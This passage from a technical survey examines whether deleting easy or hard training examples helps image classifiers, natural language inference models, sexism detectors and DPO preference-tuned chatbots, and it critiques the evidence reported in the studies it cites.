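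With even less data, easy images matter more. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) reports tests with 10 or 50 images per class, which is 0.8% or 4% of ImageNet. With 10 per class, the best subsets tended to come from first discarding a large share of the images, such as the hardest 90%. With 50 per class, discarding the hardest 50% to 70% worked best.

### Classes that lose more than others

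A score can rank almost all the images of one class as easy and almost all those of another as hard, so removing images by score can unbalance the classes. Sorscher and colleagues measured class balance by taking two classes at random, dividing the size of the smaller by the size of the larger, and averaging over pairs. If three classes keep 100, 80 and 40 images, the ratios are 80%, 40% and 50%, and the balance is 57%. Every score lowered the balance, whether it was used to delete easy or hard images, while random removal left it nearly unchanged.

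Sorscher and colleagues therefore guaranteed each class at least half of an equal share of the kept images. With 20% of ImageNet removed, an equal share is about 1,025 images per class, so the minimum is about 512. All results in the benchmark table include this minimum, and accuracy was lower without it. Cluster distance itself needs no labels, but enforcing a minimum per class does. With 20% removed, cluster distance averaged 90.10% accuracy over four runs without the minimum, against 90.47% with it. When there are no labels, they suggest balancing clusters instead, but they leave open how to choose the right amount of balancing.

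Average accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of damage. Each ImageNet class counts for one thousandth of the average, so if accuracy on one class falls from 70% to zero, the average falls by 0.07 points. Gains in other classes can also offset larger losses. If accuracy drops by 20 points in 50 classes and rises by just over one point in the other 950, the average stays the same.

Sorscher and colleagues measured accuracy on each class after removing 20% of the training images with EL2N, memorisation or cluster distance. Accuracy on most classes stayed close to its full-data level, with a very small drop in the classes that were already the hardest. They also tested networks on 17 collections of distorted or restyled images. Average accuracy was 58.2% after training on the full dataset, 57.4% after removing 40% of the training images by cluster distance, and 56.0% after removing half.

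Results are worse for other scores and higher removal rates. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured worst-class accuracy for several scores. Dynamic uncertainty was arguably the best score by average accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, but it did very badly on the worst class in both cases. When it was used to reduce CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size, some classes lost all their examples. It removed examples most heavily from the classes that the network already found difficult, which protects average accuracy at the expense of those classes.

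In their retest, Cho and colleagues found that dynamic uncertainty did worse than random removal at every rate, and they attributed this to their short training of 90 passes. Vysogorets and colleagues also trained for 90 passes on ImageNet, so given the result above, the length of training cannot be the whole explanation.

Their remedy gives each class a quota of images to keep, in proportion to its error rate on held-out images, and then deletes at random within the class. If two classes of equal size have error rates of 10% and 30%, and half the data must be removed, the first class keeps 25% of its images and the second keeps 75%. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised the accuracy of the worst class from 35.8% on the full dataset to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. On ImageNet, the worst class also did better than with the full dataset.

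The quotas and the random deletion both matter here. Vysogorets and colleagues show why with two classes on a line, one centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and one centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide class. Moving it towards the narrow class makes both errors 9.1% and raises the average error by about 0.7 points. Randomly deleting examples until the narrow class has half as many as the wide class produces this shift. Deleting the points nearest the two class centres, as the version of cluster distance that uses labels does, also removes more of the narrow class, but it hardly moves the boundary because all the examples close to the boundary stay.

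Equal quotas did not fix EL2N's poor accuracy on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10. With 10% of the ImageNet images kept, its accuracy was 17.5 points below that of random removal. With 5% kept, Liu and Han found that 48% of the images EL2N chose were among the fifth of their class farthest from the class centre, so the network saw few typical examples of any class.

### Selecting without labels or difficulty

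Random removal keeps class proportions roughly intact without using class labels. Schuller and Ganacim's method from October 2026 tries to improve on random removal while keeping that property, and it ignores the difficulty of examples. They describe a selection procedure as a list of probabilities, one for every possible subset. The procedures that give unbiased averages satisfy a set of linear constraints, and the expected sampling error is a linear function of the probabilities. Finding the unbiased procedure with the lowest expected error is therefore a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, but it has one variable per subset and is far too large to solve directly.

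They search for a good solution instead. They divide the dataset at random into blocks of the desired size, then propose swaps of two images from different blocks, accepting a swap if it spreads the images within the blocks farther apart. Finally, they pick one block at random, so every image has the same chance of being chosen.

Schuller and Ganacim tested this on datasets smaller than ImageNet. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Greedy spreading repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already chosen.

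| Share of CIFAR-10 kept | Linear-programming method | Random removal | Greedy spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.30% | 38.20% | 34.93% |
| 10% | 76.91% | 76.35% | 75.73% |
| 30% | 90.59% | 90.49% | 91.03% |

Liu and Han's ResNet-18 reached 95.42% on the full dataset with similar training, so a gap of almost 5 points remains even with 30% kept. The method never did worse than random removal on average, but the gains are small. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it reached 89.60% with a tenth of the images, against 89.57% for random removal. The CIFAR-10 test also used labels, because the distances between images came from a network trained on the labelled data for 10 passes. A faster version of the method processed 4.2 million items in 153 seconds, so ImageNet's size would not be an obstacle.

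## Language inference: the same deletion on different datasets

Most of the image networks described so far learned from scratch. Researchers usually pretrain language models on a large body of text and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. Much of the evidence on deleting easy text examples comes from one such task, natural language inference. Deleting the same share of examples by the same score lowered accuracy by one point on one natural language inference dataset and by seven points on another.

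Each example consists of a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), cannot be true (contradiction), or could be true or false (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example whose premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is an entailment. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she takes no money for them is a contradiction. The three labels are about equally common in the main datasets, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 33%.

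### Pointwise V-information

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduced a difficulty score called pointwise V-information (PVI), which measures how much the input helps a particular kind of model predict the correct label. V is the set of such models, for example every version of BERT (a widely used pretrained language model) that fine-tuning could produce. Encrypted sentences would still determine the label in principle, but BERT could not use them, so the average PVI would drop towards zero.

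Computing the score takes two fine-tuned copies of the model:

1. Fine-tune one copy on the examples in the usual way.
2. Fine-tune the other copy on the same labels with an empty input. This copy can learn only how common each label is.
3. For each example, compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct label.

PVI = log₂ p(correct label | input) − log₂ p(correct label | empty input)

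With three equally common labels, the empty-input copy gives the correct one a probability of 1/3. If the other copy gives it 0.95, the PVI is −0.07 + 1.58 = 1.51 bits, and the example is easy. If it gives 0.10, the PVI is −3.32 + 1.58 = −1.74 bits. A negative value means the model would have done better without reading the example, which can happen because the label is wrong.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions changed from mostly right to mostly wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits on each of three datasets. With three equally common labels, 0.5 bits corresponds to a probability of 0.47 for the correct label, close to the point where another label can become more probable. When the labels are equally common, the second term of the formula is the same for every example, so PVI ranks examples in the same order as the probability of the correct label. Examples with a rare label get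 a higher PVI for the same probability.

Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated PVI on held-out examples, because a model can give a high probability to the label of a training example just by memorising it. They also found that the PVI ranking was stable across models only when the input was informative. On SNLI, an English inference dataset with 550,000 training examples, the scores from different models correlated at above 0.80. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which was much harder for BERT, the correlation was between 0.40 and 0.65.

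### Three Chinese datasets

Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, used PVI to delete easy examples from three Chinese inference datasets. OCNLI has 40,340 training examples originally written in Chinese. CMNLI has 391,783, mostly translated from English and covering genres such as news and fiction. CINLI has 80,124, built around idioms and colloquial expressions.

They fine-tuned a Chinese version of BERT on each full training set, calculated the PVI of every training example, and deleted the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. For each deletion level, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the remaining examples for two passes and measured its accuracy on the same test set.

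| Removal rate | OCNLI | CMNLI | CINLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.59% | 79.99% | 91.14% |
| 10% | 68.85% | 79.94% | 91.31% |
| 20% | 66.20% | 79.23% | 90.76% |
| 30% | 62.60% | 79.03% | 89.04% |
| 50% | 49.37% | 61.99% | 77.70% |
| 90% | 22.97% | 17.27% | 48.70% |

With 30% of the training examples removed, the accuracy gap is 6.99 points on OCNLI, 2.10 on CINLI and 0.96 on CMNLI. Removing 20% of OCNLI lowers accuracy more than removing 30% of either other dataset. Chen and Zhou recommend removing about 10% of OCNLI and about 30% of CINLI, because they think the amount of redundant data depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

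Their abstract summarises the results more favourably, reporting that removing 10% to 30% of the data lowers accuracy by between 0.0001% and 0.76%. The larger figure is the loss on CMNLI with 20% removed. Accuracy fell by more than 0.76 points in four of the nine combinations of dataset and removal rate in the 10% to 30% range. The smaller figure looks like a slip in units, since the smallest loss in their results is 0.01 percentage points, or 0.0001 as a fraction.

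The experiment used a single random seed, so it can't separate small losses from chance. Chen and Zhou repeated a related experiment three times with Qwen3-0.6B, a small general-purpose language model. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.29 points on the full OCNLI set and 0.63 with 10% of the examples removed and the rest sorted from easy to hard. The changes at 10% in the table, a loss of 0.74 on OCNLI and a gain of 0.17 on CINLI, could therefore be noise. The losses on OCNLI at 20% and 30% are much too large to be noise. Qwen's accuracy on CINLI fell from 91.67% to 90.07% with 30% removed, which supports a real loss there too.

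The ranking may be less reliable on OCNLI than on the other two datasets. Chen and Zhou scored the examples that the model had just trained on, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues used held-out ones. The scoring model classified 89.29% of OCNLI correctly, apparently on its training examples, but a model trained the same way classified only 69.59% of the test set correctly. The gap is about 9 points on CMNLI and 6 on CINLI. Some hard OCNLI examples may therefore have a high PVI only because the model had memorised them.

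### Balancing the labels, and comparing with random removal

Deleting by PVI changed the mix of labels. To measure this, Chen and Zhou trained a model on the remaining examples with their inputs left empty, so that it could only guess the most common label. With half of CINLI removed, this model was right 65% of the time, so one label made up about two-thirds of the remaining examples. They then repeated the experiment, deleting the same share of examples from each label.

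| Dataset and removal rate | Gap, easiest overall removed (points) | Gap, easiest of each label removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OCNLI, 30% | 6.99 | 1.86 |
| CMNLI, 30% | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| CINLI, 30% | 2.10 | 0.74 |
| OCNLI, 50% | 20.22 | 11.85 |
| CMNLI, 50% | 18.00 | 32.58 |
| CINLI, 50% | 13.44 | 7.41 |

Balancing recovered most of the accuracy lost on OCNLI at 30% removed, so much of the difference between the datasets at that rate came from the changed mix of labels. Balancing didn't help on CMNLI, and at 50% it made accuracy far worse. Each entry comes from one seed, so some of these differences must be due to chance. On OCNLI, for example, the balanced model did slightly better with 30% removed than with 20%. One entry in the balanced results is probably an error, because the CINLI figures are identical at 40% and 90% removed.

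Chen and Zhou also deleted examples at random and found that removing the easy ones, as ranked by PVI, did no better. They suggest that a model trained only on difficult examples focuses too much on edge cases, while a random subset keeps some easy ones. Scoring also requires a full two-pass training run, plus a run for the empty-input copy. Removing 30% of the data saves 0.6 passes per later run, so even if accuracy held, it would take four later runs to make up for the first of these.

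When Chen and Zhou trained Qwen3-0.6B on all of OCNLI, sorted from easy to hard, its average accuracy over three runs rose from 69.15% to 70.32%. In this case the easy examples were useful early in training, and the gain disappeared when 10% of them were missing.

### Dataset size and what pretraining supplies

CMNLI has almost ten times as many examples as OCNLI. With 30% removed, it still has about 274,000, nearly seven times the full OCNLI set, so it is not surprising that accuracy falls little. Size explains less at higher removal rates. Half of CMNLI is still about 196,000 examples, yet accuracy drops by 18 points, and with 60% removed it is 34.94%, about the same as guessing. The examples left after deletion by PVI are unrepresentative, and a model trained on as many typical examples would do much better. On SNLI, training on a random third (about 182,000 examples) lowers a strong model's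 accuracy by less than a point, as the results below show.

CINLI has only twice as many examples as OCNLI, and here Chen and Zhou attribute the different results to pretraining. They argue that idioms have fixed meanings and that many of them already appeared in the Chinese BERT model's pretraining text, so fine-tuning has to teach the model little more than how to match known meanings to the three labels. OCNLI requires more varied reasoning from context, so the model depends more on the training examples. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by using a model that had not been pretrained.

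Some indirect support comes from Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), who used the same method in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* to filter the language dataset SNLI and the image dataset ImageNet. On most of their unusual test sets, a language model fine-tuned on the filtered third of SNLI did better than one fine-tuned on all of it. On unusual photographs, an image network trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet reached 10.4% accuracy, against 20.6% for the full set and 8.5% for a random 40%. They attribute the contrast partly to pretraining, which had already given the language model good representations of text, while the image network had to learn everything from ImageNet.

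### Shortcuts in the wording

An example can also be easy because its wording reveals the label. To build SNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Many workers took the same shortcuts, such as adding "not" or "nobody" to write a contradiction, or replacing "dog" with "animal" to write an entailment. Neutral hypotheses often add a reason or a purpose, which makes them longer.

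Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It predicted 67.0% of the SNLI labels correctly and about 53% of those in MultiNLI, a similar English dataset that covers more genres, although the task makes no sense without a premise. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the same effect in bits. The hypothesis alone gave BERT between 0.55 and 0.59 bits of information about the label, depending on the class, and the complete example gave between 1.06 and 1.31. Shuffling all the words reduced this information only slightly, so BERT relied mostly on which words appeared, regardless of their order.

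Such shortcuts are common outside SNLI too. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites a finding that models given only the hypothesis beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *IndoNLI* (2021), a study of an Indonesian dataset, puts hypothesis-only accuracy on OCNLI at about 66%. Chen and Zhou's model reached 69.59% on OCNLI with both sentences. The models and test sets may differ, but the comparison suggests that a model can get much of its OCNLI accuracy from the hypothesis alone.

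Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting examples like these so that the model has to learn real inference, and gave two reasons why this might fail. The first is that deletion can create a new shortcut. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", and 80 of them are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. If someone deletes the 80 as easy, every remaining hypothesis with "no" is neutral or an entailment. A model trained on these learns that "no" rules out a contradiction, and it will be wrong about most hypotheses containing "no" in an ordinary test set.

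The other reason is that many shortcuts are also correct inferences. A dog is an animal, and deleting the examples that the model gets right because of this fact may stop it from learning the relation. Chen and Zhou explain the losses on OCNLI similarly, saying that the deleted examples had taught a basic pattern, the link between negation and contradiction.

The reversed shortcut may help explain why accuracy is only 22.97% on OCNLI and 17.27% on CMNLI when 90% of the training examples are removed. Random guessing would get about 33%, so these models must have learned patterns that are wrong for most test examples. The hardest tenth of a dataset consists mainly of examples whose labels contradict what the scoring model learned from the rest, and some of those labels are errors. In one OCNLI example labelled entailment, the premise is a question about whether somebody is going to a school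 in the south, and the hypothesis is that national defence needs no strengthening. Its PVI of −6.56 means that the scoring model gave this label a probability of roughly 0.4%.

### SNLI with almost half the examples removed

English results look better, at least for some scores. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, fine-tuned a small BERT model on SNLI and compared five difficulty scores, with three training runs for each result. The best was the variance of gradients. At ten points during training, they measured how strongly the model's raw output for the correct label responded to small changes in the input, then took the variance of those measurements. An example with a low variance is considered easy because the model's response to it changed little during training.

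| Training data | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI | 85.52% | 0 |
| 45% removed, lowest variance of gradients | 85.04% | 0.48 |
| 45% removed, fewest forgetting events | 84.58% | 0.94 |

Both scores beat random removal at this rate. The variance of gradients worked better when each example was compared only with others of the same label. Without this step, contradictions took up too much of the remaining set, and accuracy was 84.60% with a standard deviation of 1.50 points.

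PVI did no better here than in the Chinese experiments, although Anand and colleagues averaged it over ten seeds. Once more than about 5% to 10% of the examples were removed, it generally did not beat random removal. The good result on SNLI therefore depends on the score as well as on the dataset. Nobody has reported the variance of gradients on the three Chinese datasets.

Scores that work well on images are harder to use in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model learns the task so fast. Forgetting events were rare, so Anand and colleagues had to check every training example every 50 updates to tell examples apart. Most examples still had a score of zero, and they chose among the examples partly at random. They had to measure EL2N in the second pass through the training set, because by the sixth the model had nearly memorised it and the scores of the easiest half differed by only about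 0.0001. The error in a score averaged over ten runs was about 0.003, so the ranking within that half would have been almost entirely noise. Even when measured early, EL2N beat random removal only up to about 25% removed.

Anand and colleagues also tested the variance of gradients on Japanese requests to a commercial voice assistant. Removing 52% of the training data this way raised errors in identifying a request's topic by 2.9% relative to training on the full set, compared with 6.0% for random removal. In an 11-day trial with real users, a model trained on about half of the historical data had no overall increase in predicted failures, though failures rose by 0.56% among the less common requests. The scores worked better when examples were compared across the whole dataset rather than within each class, the opposite of the SNLI result.

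### Sexism detection: when easy means rare

In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) tested PVI, EL2N and the variance of gradients on social media posts labelled sexist or not sexist. Of the 23,541 training posts, 4,676 (about 20%) are sexist. Deleting the easiest 20% by PVI removed almost all the sexist posts.

This follows from the formula for PVI. The copy of the model that gets an empty input gives "sexist" a probability of about 0.20 and "not sexist" about 0.80. If the copy that reads the post is certain and correct, a sexist post has a PVI of 2.33 bits, while a post that is not sexist has at most 0.32. A sexist post outranks every post that is not sexist when the model gives its label a probability above 0.25, even though the model misclassifies it at any probability below 0.5. PVI measures how much reading the post raises the probability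 of the correct label, and a rare label starts with a lower probability. The easiest 20% is 4,708 posts, almost exactly the number of sexist posts.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measured the effect with macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight. It is a better measure than accuracy here because a model that never flags anything would be right on 80% of the test posts. The score fell steeply as they removed more of the PVI-easy posts, both on the original test set and on posts from other sources, because the model no longer had enough sexist posts to learn what they look like.

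EL2N has no term for label frequency. Deleting the posts it ranks as easy did not worsen the imbalance, but it did not beat random removal either. Deleting the posts it ranks as hard eliminated most of the sexist ones at removal rates above 25%, so the same sexist posts could be easy by PVI and hard by EL2N. Removing low-variance posts, the method that had worked on SNLI, did no better than random removal up to 30% and much worse after that. Removing up to half of the posts at random barely changed the score. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore advise against deleting only easy or only hard examples from such data.

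### Accuracy on other test sets

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on them will score well. Finding out whether deletion changes what the model learns requires test examples collected in a different way. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of test set in *Dataset Cartography*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, and recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct label after each pass through the training data. They call the average of these probabilities the example's confidence and their standard deviation its variability. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, which makes them "easy to learn". Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn" and often have wrong labels. Those with high variability are "ambiguous".

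They then trained new models on the most ambiguous third of each dataset, which leaves out most of the easiest examples and also the hardest ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full set | Random third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| SNLI | Diagnostic inference questions | 61.8% | 60.4% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 90.2% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
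| MultiNLI | Diagnostic inference questions | 65.0% | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| WinoGrande | WinoGrande | 79.7% | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

On SNLI and MultiNLI, training on even a random third of the examples lowers accuracy on the original test set by less than a point, so choosing examples by a score could improve little on random selection. WinoGrande and the Winograd Schema Challenge both ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. On WinoGrande, which has only about 40,000 examples, the choice of examples matters far more. Training on the third with the highest confidence gave 69.4% accuracy, almost four points below a random third. For all three datasets, training on the ambiguous third gave better results than training on the full set on test sets other than the original. The figures for SNLI and MultiNLI are the best of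 three runs, so they are all slightly too high. Finding the ambiguous examples also requires a training run on the full dataset.

Le Bras and colleagues aimed more directly at shortcuts with a method called adversarial filtering. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on a tenth of the data, use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers, and set that tenth aside.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times, train a simple linear classifier on one part of each split, and use it to predict the labels in the other part.
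3. Give each example a score equal to the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, and repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left.

An example is easy by this measure if a simple classifier can predict its label without having trained on it. The filter reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained on the filtered set on several datasets, including HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but does not follow from it.

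| Test | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in another order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a stretch of the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Diagnostic questions on world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test with spelling noise and similar changes | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The gains are large on HANS, which was built to catch models that rely on shared words, and small or absent elsewhere. HANS results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points for the filtered model in the second row.

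Le Bras and colleagues report that accuracy on SNLI dropped from 92.6% to 62.6% after a stricter filter, which left 92,000 training examples. But they filtered the evaluation examples too, which made the test harder. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The drop to 62.6% therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose on the original test set if its easy training examples were deleted. For comparison, a model trained on 92,000 random examples reached 88.3% on the original test set.

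Swayamdipta and colleagues provide a partial answer, because they applied the same kind of filter to the WinoGrande training data and kept a third of it. Training on that third instead of the full set lowered accuracy on WinoGrande's own questions from 79.7% to 76.8% and raised it on the Winograd Schema Challenge from 86.0% to 86.6%. The WinoGrande comparison isn't quite the ordinary one, since WinoGrande's creators had already filtered its official test set in the same way.

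### Easy examples and the start of training

Swayamdipta and colleagues also found that a model may fail to learn at all without easy examples. They trained on smaller and smaller sets of the most ambiguous WinoGrande examples. The model learned well with 25% of the dataset or more, but did no better than guessing with 17% or less, even when they restarted training several times. Random subsets failed only when they shrank to 1% of the dataset, so the small number of examples was not the cause.

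They then took the ambiguous 17%, about 7,000 examples, and replaced a tenth of them with easy ones. Training succeeded, and accuracy on WinoGrande was higher than with a random subset of the same size, but it fell again when they replaced too many. Accuracy on the Winograd Schema Challenge was no better than with a random subset, and sometimes worse. A few hundred easy examples were enough for the model to start learning, but Swayamdipta and colleagues leave open how to find the right number for a given dataset.

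## Small and large models: whether the same examples count as easy

Most of the experiments so far fixed the model and varied the dataset, the score or the removal rate. But an example that is easy for one model can be hard for another, so small and large models may need different examples removed. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested this with language models of three sizes. Contrary to the idea of deleting easy data, removing the difficult examples improved the models. The smaller the model, the more examples were too difficult for it.

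### Preference tuning

Developers often finish training a chatbot on pairs of answers. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and the model learns to favour answers like the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to do this. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage, called the reference model:

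margin = β · [ log( p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ]

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) )

Here p is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant set to 0.01 in this study. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer e³⁰ times more probable and the rejected one e⁷⁰ times less probable, the margin is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. If training shifts the probabilities equally far in favor of the rejected answer, the margin is −1 and the loss rises to 1.31.

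Gao and colleagues first checked that some pairs are consistently harder than others. For 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the update step after which the margin stayed above 0.4. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained on ten different subsets of the data, learned the pairs in much the same order. Measuring this for a whole dataset would take too long, so they used a cheaper score, the validation loss:

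1. Split the pairs at random into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half, and use it to compute the loss on every pair in the other half.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, and average the three losses for each pair.

Pairs with a low average loss count as easy. This average correlated closely with the learning order (0.92 to 0.93). Each model scores only pairs it did not train on, so memorisation can't make a hard pair look easy, as it may have done on the Chinese inference dataset OCNLI. The six scoring runs each use half the data, so together they take as much computation as three full runs. The method therefore improves the model but doesn't save computation.

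### The easy share at 3B, 7B and 14B

Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen-2.5 open-weight language models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on about 7,000 pairs each, sorted from easiest to hardest. During training they measured the win rate, which is the share of 805 test prompts on which another model, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to that of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate rose and then fell as the pairs became harder. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the results of ten runs and counted the pairs before its peak as easy.

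| Model size | Easy share | Difficult pairs (of about 7,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 63.7% | 2,540 |
| 7B | 71.2% | 2,020 |
| 14B | 81.3% | 1,310 |

"Easy" is broader here than in the image studies, because it includes every pair up to the point where adding more does harm. The percentages depend on the shape of the fitted curve and come from one family of models and one small dataset. The order of the three sizes is probably more reliable than the percentages.

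Gao and colleagues also found that pairs that were easy for a smaller model tended to be easy for a larger one, and pairs that were difficult for a larger model tended to be difficult for a smaller one. Some of the overlap among easy pairs is due to chance. The 14B model's easy set contains 81.3% of all pairs, so it would contain about 81% of the 3B model's easy pairs even if the two rankings were unrelated. The overlap among difficult pairs is better evidence that the models agree, because by chance only about 36% of the 14B model's difficult pairs would also be difficult for the 3B model. If the easy sets are fully nested, about 1,230 pairs help the 14B model and hurt the 3B model, so no single filtered dataset suits both.

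### Results with and without the difficult pairs

The main comparison uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, and two models of similar size, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of the pairs, as measured by validation loss, and trained on them from easy to hard. They also tested the models on GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics problems.

| Training pairs | Mistral-7B, win rate | Llama-3-8B, win rate | Mistral-7B, GSM8K accuracy | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K accuracy |
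|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | 6.2% | 4.6% | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| All | 12.5% | 15.5% | 30.4% | 54.8% |
| Easiest half | 28.9% | 25.3% | 14.5% | 48.8% |

Training on the easiest half of the pairs more than doubled Mistral's win rate compared with training on all of them. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, which this method favours. With a correction for length, the win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. The figures for training on all pairs come from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in training may also contribute. In their own runs on four models, Gao and colleagues estimated that the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Shuffling the easy pairs gave similar results, so sorting them mattered little. The main comparison doesn't include training on a random half, so it doesn't separate the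 benefit of selecting pairs by score from any benefit of training on fewer pairs.

The win rate does not reflect the fall in GSM8K accuracy. Gao and colleagues say Mistral's accuracy dropped because many of the deleted pairs involved mathematics and because the tuned model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test does not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought its accuracy back to 28.6%. They suggest that larger models avoid the problem, since the 9B model Gemma-2 lost less than a point compared with training on all pairs. Size is a doubtful explanation, because the 7B Qwen model lost only 2.4 points and the 8B Llama model lost 6.1.

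### Why the difficult pairs did harm

Wrong labels are a plausible cause. Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, and the win rate still fell. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch didn't help either. They conclude that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. But the swap also corrupted many correct labels, so the test can't rule out labeling errors among the very hardest pairs.

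Their own examples suggest that such errors exist. The easiest pairs contrast a plain, correct answer with a rambling one full of giggles. Around the 60% mark, the pairs have correct labels but need skills such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest pairs the styles are reversed. In one, the rejected answer is a plain "Yes." and the preferred one is an excited ramble about the World Cup. This pair will be difficult for a model of any size that has learned from thousands of easy pairs to avoid such rambling.

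The DPO loss itself may be part of the problem. When two answers are similar, training on the pair can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by the gap between the two answers' quality ratings, which come with the dataset. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and the win rate fell as the gap shrank. They then used DPO only for the easier pairs, and trained on the preferred answers alone for the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, about 12% of UltraFeedback. This did better than DPO on all three of their benchmarks, so the difficult pairs were useful under a different loss. But Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps overlapped heavily between pairs with low and high validation loss, so the two groups may be describing different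 pairs.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ranked pairs by the DPO margin and kept the 10% with the smallest margins, which are the hardest. The validation loss is a function of this margin and ranks pairs in the reverse order, so the two groups kept opposite ends of nearly the same scale. Qi and colleagues report that the hardest tenth did better than the full dataset in more than 67.5% of their cases, which include training reward models as well as tuning chatbots. They argue that easy pairs barely change the model because a pair's weight in the DPO update is 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.02 at a margin of 4.

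The choice of scoring model may explain part of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues usually took the margins from a model that had already been preference-tuned, then trained a different one. A small margin from a strong, finished model may reflect a close call between two good answers, while the same margin from a model halfway through training may mean it hasn't yet learned to tell the answers apart. This doesn't explain why the pairs with the smallest margins, including those the scoring model ranks the wrong way round, did not fill the training set with errors.

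### Choosing data for a large model with a small one

If small and large models agree on which examples are easy, a small model can score the examples with less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model on pairs that 3B models had ranked. The ranking helped, but slightly less than one made by 7B models.

The same idea was tested earlier in image classification. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events with a ResNet-18 and used the ranking to choose training images for a WideResNet, which has roughly three times as many weights. With 30% of CIFAR-10 removed, the WideResNet's accuracy stayed close to its best. They also found reasonably strong agreement between the images that the ResNet-18 never forgot and the easiest images for a much smaller network with two convolutional layers. The ResNet-18 took 2 hours to train and the WideResNet 8, so scoring with the ResNet-18 instead of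 the WideResNet saves 6 hours. Scoring for 2 hours and then training the WideResNet on 70% of the images for the same number of passes takes about 7.6 hours, which is 0.4 hours less than training it on all the images. Later runs can reuse the scores, so each saves 2.4 hours.

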